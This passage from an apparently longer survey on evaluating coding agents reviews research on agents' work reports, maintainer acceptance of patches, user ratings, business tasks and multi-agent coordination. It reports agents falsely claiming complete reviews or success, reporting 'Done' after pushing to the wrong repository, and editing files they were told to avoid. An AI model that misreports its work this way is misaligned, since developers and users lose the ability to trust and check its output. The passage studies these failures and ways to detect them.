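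The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their readers at least knew that the review was partial.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, use a broader definition. They count a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicts it or it goes beyond what the record establishes. Suppose the agent that adds a day to every date writes, "All exported dates are now correct." Nothing in its record contradicts this, so it has not overclaimed by Smyth and colleagues' definition. Yang and colleagues would still count the claim as unfaithful, because a test with one invoice doesn't establish that all the dates are right.

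A study of 339 claims from real SWE-chat sessions, in which a user had challenged the agent and the agent had conceded the point, found that 69.3% overstated the success of the work. Others misdescribed a count or a test result, attributed evidence to the wrong file or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation. In many of the overstatements, the agent had done real work. In one session, it merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, and the user's pull request had not changed.

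The 69.3% is a share of the false claims that users noticed and agents admitted, not of all reports. It may also overstate this category, since a broken feature is easier to notice than a wrong explanation. Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 435 work reports from SWE-chat to better estimate how common the problem is, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.2% of them.

A smaller study, *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026), found more favourable results. It tested 14 combinations of model and harness on short jobs in small repositories. Each job had a proper solution, a shortcut that looked finished, and a hidden check. In 12 runs each, most combinations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, while Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice.

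Twelve runs can't rule out an occasional false report, because an agent that made one in 22% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of making none in twelve. The same study found a weakness that the shortcut count doesn't measure. When a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted, Codex went along without mentioning the contradiction in all six replies, while Claude Code never went along silently.

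Still, the contrast with the other two studies is probably real, and the length of the work may explain much of it. On a short job, doing the work takes an agent little more effort than claiming to have done it. Smyth and colleagues made their reviews long and tedious, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce overclaiming. The rates they found are a reason for caution about large reviews, but they are a poor estimate for ordinary bug fixes.

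### Using self-assessments

An agent's assessment of its own work is most credible when it is unfavourable. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build other agents, nine reports conflicted with the record, and all nine had claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with it. If an agent admits that its work is incomplete or has failed, a developer can send it back without further checks, but the lack of such an admission is no reason to accept the work.

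Confidence estimates are more useful when a team ties them to past results. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, store each task with the agent's stated confidence and the eventual grade. For a new task, their method finds the 50 most similar cases in which the agent was about equally confident and calculates how often it was right. It then shows the model some of these cases, asks for a revised estimate and averages that estimate with the past success rate. If an agent says it is 90% confident but has solved only 60% of similar tasks, its estimate goes down. Holding back the 10% of work with the lowest estimates raised the success rate of the rest by up to 8.7 points on agent tasks. The method needs trustworthy grades for earlier work, which a team without good tests won't have.

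Checking a report against the agent's trajectory also seems easier than judging whether the code is right. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which breaks a report into claims and compares each with the trajectory. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 2% of the faithful ones. That gives a Youden's index (J in the previous section) of about 0.85, compared with 0.15 for the best code reviewer in BOBA. The true gap may be smaller, because the tasks are different and the same team annotated the test data and wrote the categories that guided the detector.

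Yang and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers score an agent's report separately from the task. An evaluator could pair the same work with an overstated report, an accurate one and one so cautious that it hides real progress. All three should get the same mark for the task, but only the accurate one should get full marks for reporting. Without the cautious version, an agent could score well by claiming almost nothing.

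They also recommend that an agent claiming success name the version of the code it means, the conditions it tested, the output that supports the claim and anything it has not checked. For the date bug, a useful report would include the command and its output, showing that the 09:00 and 20:00 invoices both have the date 14 March in the exported file. The agent would add that it has not tested customers whose clocks are ahead of universal time, so the developer can see which case to test next.

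At least one check should come from outside the agent, such as the project's own tests, an example from the person who made the request, or a trial on real work. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), a program for building software passed every test the agents had written but could initially build little more than a simple C program. Trying it on real software exposed missing features that took about another week to add.

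An outside check can help even if it doesn't explain the fault. When BOBA's agents were told only that verification had failed and had one chance to repair the work, the average share of 20-request sequences they completed rose from 51% to 59%. The repairs also broke working code in some sequences, raising the share with a newly broken test by 3 to 9 percentage points. More detail helps. For the two models tested with repeated messages, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of saying that the work was wrong.

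## What do tests of one agent working for one developer leave out?

In most of the tests described so far, one agent works in one repository on one request, phrased as a developer would phrase it, and gets its score when it submits its patch. A simulated user adds a conversation, but it is still between one agent and one person, who can usually program.

In ordinary use, someone has to accept the patch and maintain it. The person who asked for the work has to find the agent worth using, and may not be able to read code. Other agents may be changing the same files at the same time.

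### Would the maintainer accept the patch?

A patch can pass every test and still ignore the project's conventions or duplicate code the project already has. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would accept such patches. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five models wrote for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Nearly all the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from an AI.

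The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68%, perhaps because reviewers differ in taste and projects change their standards. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 34/68 = 50%. A model that did as well as the human contributors would get 100%.

On average, the share of patches that passed the tests was 34.9 points higher than the share maintainers would have accepted, or 24.2 points higher after the adjustment. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The adjusted gap is uncertain because the adjustment relies on only 47 human patches. If the true acceptance rate for human patches were 54% or 80%, both of which fit the data, the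 adjusted gap would be about 16 or 29 points.

The maintainers rejected patches for poor code quality, for damaging other parts of the project, or for failing to fix the problem. The Decoder notes that many of the rejections were for basic functional errors, not only for style. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting every patch that a maintainer considered at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, but the models still scored only about half as well as they did on the tests.

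The gap varied considerably by project, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. This variation may also reflect differences between reviewers, since Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each. METR also found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year and was not statistically significant.

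METR does not conclude that the models are incapable of writing acceptable patches, because each model had one attempt and never saw the maintainer's comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Better prompts might fix many of the style problems. The study covers three of the benchmark's twelve projects, one harness and models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. The human patches also had an advantage, since they are already in the project and a maintainer might recognise them.

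The closest follow-up with newer models is a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe 150 tasks they built with the maintainers of 36 projects. For each task, a maintainer wrote the criteria for merging a patch. A patch that fails any criterion marked as a *blocker* scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. The checks include running the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, and limiting which files the patch may change. An LLM judge assesses readability and style.

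Claude Opus 4.8, the best model when the benchmark appeared in June 2026, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. In one task, it had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ program. It used the function only for the first line of each long warning and printed the rest the old way. The output was correct, but a later change to the function would affect only the first line, a problem the maintainer had classed as a blocker.

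FrontierCode supports METR's main point but does not replicate its measurement, because Lu, Pan and colleagues don't report how many of the same patches would pass on tests alone. Cognition also sells a coding agent and chose the tasks to be hard. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a later revision gives zero to runs that looked up a solution. Cognition has since moved its leaderboard to version 2.0. The June scores are therefore a poor guide to current models.

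### Is a merge the end of the work?

Acceptance by a maintainer is a stricter standard than passing tests, but maintainers miss faults too. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. If 10% of human merges needed a fix, about 15% of agent merges would. The agent that wrote the original pull request also wrote the fix in 69.6% of cases. When they were merged, the pull requests that later needed a fix looked almost the same as the others, so reviewers had little warning.

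*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes meant to make programs faster. Of 30 such changes written by agents and merged by maintainers, 18 delivered the speedup, while 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Many of the changes came with tests, but in 17 of 28 cases these tests also passed on the old code.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), a manual review of 717 cases, advises against replacing benchmark scores with the share of an agent's pull requests that projects merge. That share reflects the project as well as the agent, because projects reject some pull requests for reasons connected with their own workflow, and reviewers sometimes finish an agent's patch themselves. Comparing AI code with human code also hides differences among agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 pull requests and found that, on several measures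 of quality and maintenance, five commercial agents differed more from one another than from people.

### Do users prefer the agent with the better score?

Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, ran experiments on a web platform for the OpenHands agent, where about 15,000 people brought their own programming work. They randomly assigned each new conversation to one of two versions of the agent. Whenever the agent finished a piece of work, they asked the user in the chat window to rate it from one to five stars.

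Users rated 1,747 of more than 36,000 sessions, about 5%. To make use of the rest, the researchers trained a model to predict ratings from 15 features of a session, such as the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent uploaded its code to the project. Their method, PULSE, combines real and predicted ratings the same way the paired audit combines true labels and an LLM judge's verdicts. Suppose the real ratings average 4.1 stars, and the predictions average 4.2 on the rated sessions and 4.0 on the others. If the predictions get a weight of 0.5, the estimate is 4.1 + 0.5 × (4.0 − 4.2) = 4.0 stars.

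Chen, Malhotra and colleagues report that the predictions narrowed their confidence intervals by 39.5% on average. That reduction is surprisingly large, because the predicted ratings had a correlation of only 0.29 with the real ones. In theory, a predictor with correlation r can shrink an interval to no less than √(1 − r²) of its width, a reduction of about 4% here. The published intervals may therefore be too narrow, which could happen if the ratings the model was predicting were already in its training data.

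This affects two of the study's conclusions. Users rated Claude Sonnet 4 about 5.9% higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and rated the agent about 3.1% higher when it displayed its plan, but both differences were significant only with the help of the predictions. In the experiment that matters most here, GPT-5 got ratings 7.8% lower than Claude Sonnet 4, although it did better on six of seven benchmarks. The researchers matched each benchmark with sessions of a similar kind:

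| Kind of work | Users' ratings, GPT-5 compared with Claude Sonnet 4 | Benchmark result, same comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing automated builds | +24.1% | +28.9% |
| Fixing issues in existing code | +7.5% | +1.8% |
| Writing tests | +4.0% | +21.8% |
| Administrative tasks | −4.6% | −0.8% |
| Fixing vaguely described issues | −6.1% | +15.8% |
| Research | −7.8% | +14.6% |
| Writing a program from scratch | −17.9% | +19.0% |

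GPT-5 led on the benchmark but trailed in the ratings for three kinds of work, most clearly for new programs. The researchers report a weak negative correlation overall between benchmark scores and ratings, giving −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another. The seven pairs of figures in their table give about +0.3. With so few points, none of these values is distinguishable from zero. Some rows are based on as few as 35 ratings, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

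Users sent 32% fewer messages to GPT-5, and its sessions had 16% fewer code uploads, which the researchers take as a sign that people gave up earlier. If users had sent fewer messages because the agent needed less correction, its ratings should have been higher.

User ratings can also miss faults, because people give them right after the work ends, before most hidden faults have had time to appear. The sessions users chose to rate had more messages than the rest, so they may not represent all sessions. The maintainers in METR's study looked for the faults that a satisfied user might miss, so neither group's judgments can replace the other's. PULSE covers only one platform and models from 2025.

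### What if the user cannot read the code?

People now give coding agents work other than software development, such as preparing taxes or placing orders. The agent still writes programs to do it, but the user cares only about the result. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) tested agents on this kind of work in a fictional company set up in Odoo, business software for managing sales, stock, purchasing and staff. An agent built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 received instructions in business terms and had to write scripts to read and change the company's records. A separate program then compared the database with the correct final state.

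In one of the 20 scenarios, a customer wants 40 chairs for $12,000 and another wants 30 for $9,000, and company policy requires a gross margin of at least 25%. Both customers would pay $300 a chair, so each chair may cost the company at most $225. If the agent buys chairs at $240, Odoo accepts the orders as valid records, but the margin is only 20%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80% on the ten easy scenarios. Both models got much worse as the number of decisions and constraints grew. Some failures were ordinary planning mistakes, such as a feasible plan that cost too much. In others, the code ran without error and did the wrong thing:

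- A policy said to order only from American vendors. The database listed each vendor's country, but the agent selected vendors with words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names.
- The agent had to scrap circuit boards with water damage. It decided that they must be in a fridge, searched for a storage location that didn't exist, found nothing and concluded that someone had already discarded them.
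- A policy required an employee's days off to be consecutive. The agent ignored it, scheduled separate days and reported success.

The agents almost always reported success, whether or not they had succeeded. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that this is because the software gives much clearer feedback about coding mistakes than about business mistakes. For example, it immediately returns an error message for a misspelled field but not for an order from the wrong country.

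A programmer who read the vendor script would probably spot the mistake in seconds, but a purchasing manager would see a list of orders and a message that the job was finished. Tests for users like this manager should grade the final state of the records and whether the agent's report gives users enough information to check it. With a list of the chosen vendors and their countries, the manager could have caught the error without reading any code.

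The study is a small demonstration, not an estimate of how often agents fail at office work. Its models are old, and the harness gave them only a command line and very little documentation. The study also had no users, and the instructions already contained every constraint, so the results don't show whether a manager could have stated the request properly or noticed a bad outcome. One way to test whether managers notice bad outcomes would be to give them both correct and incorrect results, each with the agent's report, and count how many of the incorrect ones they accept.

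### What happens when agents share a codebase?

Suppose two developers each give the date bug to a separate agent. One agent deletes the first time conversion and the other deletes the second. Either patch alone fixes the bug. The patches change different functions, so version control merges them without a conflict, but the merged program no longer converts the time at all. The 09:00 and 20:00 invoices still show 14 March, so tests that use them pass. But an invoice stamped 03:00 on 15 March in universal time falls on the evening of 14 March in this customer's time zone, and the exported file now dates it 15 March.

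*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents avoid such problems. It has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same code and add one feature each. The features are compatible but usually require changes to overlapping code. The agents work in separate containers and can message each other at any time. When they finish, the grader merges the two patches and runs the tests for both features.

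Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half as often as a single agent adding both features. In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. The messages reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly improve success, because agreeing on who edits which lines doesn't settle what the code should do. Some agents also ignored the messages they received. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes one agent that warned its partner that adding a shared section of the file would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section.

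Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the underlying causes. In 42%, an agent knew its partner's plan but worked as though the partner's code would not exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in 26%, the agents didn't exchange the necessary information.

These results are from January 2026, and later work shows that they depend partly on how the agents are organised. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns recurring problems into team rules enforced by software, such as requiring a review whenever somebody changes a shared interface. On 47 CooperBench tasks, with the same model throughout, a single agent solved 26 and two agents using Relic solved 28, whereas pairs in the benchmark's original arrangement did worse than a single agent. The difference between 26 and 28 could easily be chance, but working in pairs no longer lowered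 the score. Du and colleagues also excluded 183 of the 652 tasks from their full run as broken. If those tasks fail for everyone, they lower the scores of single agents and pairs in the same proportion, so the finding that pairs did half as well would still hold.

### Why single-agent scores do not add up

For two agents to succeed as a team, both patches have to work and they have to work together. Leaving aside cases where one agent repairs the other's mistakes,

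$$\Pr(\text{team succeeds}) = \Pr(\text{both patches work alone}) \times \Pr(\text{merged code works} \mid \text{both work alone}).$$

A single-agent benchmark measures how often one agent's patch works, but not how often two patches that work separately break when merged. If two agents each succeed 80% of the time and their failures are independent, both patches work in 64% of cases. If a quarter of those pairs break after the merge, the team succeeds only 48% of the time.

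The problem grows quickly with the size of the team, because n agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose that each agent succeeds 90% of the time and any two patches are compatible 95% of the time, all independently of each other. A team of two then succeeds 77% of the time, a team of four 48% and a team of eight 10%. Real failures aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why a team can fail even when every member scores well alone.

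*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) separates the two factors by giving the same work to one agent and to two. Its benchmark, ParallACT, has 155 pairs of requests from two developers who may not know about each other. In some pairs, both requests require changes to the same code. For example, one developer wants sorting to ignore capitalization and the other wants an option for descending order, and both changes affect the same line. In other pairs, the changes have to share an interface, as when one agent writes a function and the other writes code that calls it. The table gives the success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of the pairs.

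| Who does the work | Competing requests | Shared interface |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, able to send messages | 20% | 63% |

Six combinations of harness and open-weight model showed the same drop on competing requests, from an average of 60% to 19%. Better individual work would not close the gap. When Claude Opus 4.8 could run the hidden tests while it worked, a single agent solved 98% of the competing pairs, but two agents working at once, each with the tests for its own request, solved 38%.

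The reasons for failure also changed. Code that didn't do what the tests required caused 92% of the single agent's failures. In 58% of the parallel failures on competing requests, each patch passed its own tests, but no way of merging them passed both sets.

The messages in this experiment were better than those in CooperBench. Most conversations were about the right piece of code, and many reached a concrete agreement. But agents checked their messages mainly at the start and end of their work. About a third of the messages went unread, and recipients read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit.

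Having agents work in turn avoids most of these problems, but when requests competed, the second agent still overwrote the first agent's work in 23% of hand-offs. Taking turns is also impractical for a large organisation, where an agent might have to wait for a hundred others.

### How often do patches clash?

CooperBench and ParallACT use tasks chosen because they require agents to coordinate, so their failure rates don't show how often ordinary parallel work goes wrong. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, looked for clashes in real projects. They took 417 pairs of merged Django pull requests that changed at least one of the same files, had agents redo both pull requests in each pair separately, and combined the results. They found a clash in only 1 of 834 runs.

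At first there seemed to be many more clashes, because the researchers had run only its own task's tests on each patch but both tasks' tests on the merged code. If patch B broke one of task A's tests by itself, the failure appeared only after the merge and looked like a clash. These false clashes almost disappeared once the researchers discarded the agents' changes to test files and ran the same tests on each patch alone and on the merged code.

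When Xia and colleagues deliberately changed the name, arguments or output of a Django function while an agent was writing code that used it, the merged code failed in 97% of runs. Telling the agent exactly what had changed prevented 82% of these failures. The high failure rate is compatible with the result from real pull requests, because those had been through review, which may have removed any conflicts between them. How often changes clash before review is still unknown, and measuring it would take records of agents working in parallel on unreviewed code.

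Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, tested what an agent needs to know in advance about a teammate's work. One agent changed an invoice amount from dollars to cents while another wrote code that added up invoices. The patches always merged cleanly, but the total was wrong in all 15 runs with Claude Opus 4.8, even when the second agent was warned that a teammate might be editing the file. With a plan that described the new format and set the order of the merges, all 15 runs succeeded. Muku wrote the planning software, and the plan supplied much better information than the warning, so the experiment can't show how much the scheduling contributed.

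These studies suggest several measures that a single-agent benchmark has no use for:

| Failure | What to measure | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Patches clash | Tests that pass with each patch alone and fail with both | Xia and colleagues |
| One agent undoes another's work | Share of hand-offs in which earlier lines are overwritten | Mediratta and colleagues |
| Agents do work that somebody must redo | Lines in conflicting edits | Muku |
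| An agent leaves its assigned area | Share of agents that edit files they were told to avoid | Muku |
| Agreements fail | Unread messages and promises without matching code | Mediratta and colleagues; Khatua and colleagues |
| Coordination costs too much | Tokens used, compared with one agent doing everything | Mediratta and colleagues |

### The case for testing one agent at a time

Single-agent tests remain the easiest way to check whether an agent can do the basic work. An evaluator can run hundreds of tasks overnight and repeat them the next day on a new version of the agent. Each comparison in PULSE took two to three weeks on a platform with thousands of users, and nobody can rerun it on the same conversations. The maintainers who built FrontierCode spent more than 40 hours on each task before any model attempted it.

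The tests are also a useful filter because failing them is usually a bad sign, even though passing them is far from enough to make a patch mergeable. In METR's small check of patches that had failed, maintainers would have accepted a patch for only 1 of 27 tasks. METR didn't choose those tasks at random, and the audits of SWE-bench Verified suggest that unfair tests are more common than this result implies.

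Above all, testing one agent makes it easier to see where a failure arose. If two agents' merged code is wrong, the cause could be either agent, the messages between them or the merge. If a user gives two stars, the reason could be the code, the wait or a request that the user regrets. Mediratta and colleagues could attribute to coordination the drop from 62% to 16% only because they knew how a single agent did on the same requests. Xia and colleagues had to test every patch alone before they could attribute a failure to a clash between patches. A team that plans to run several agents at once can do the same by keeping each agent's patch and running one combined set of tests on every patch separately and then on the merged code.
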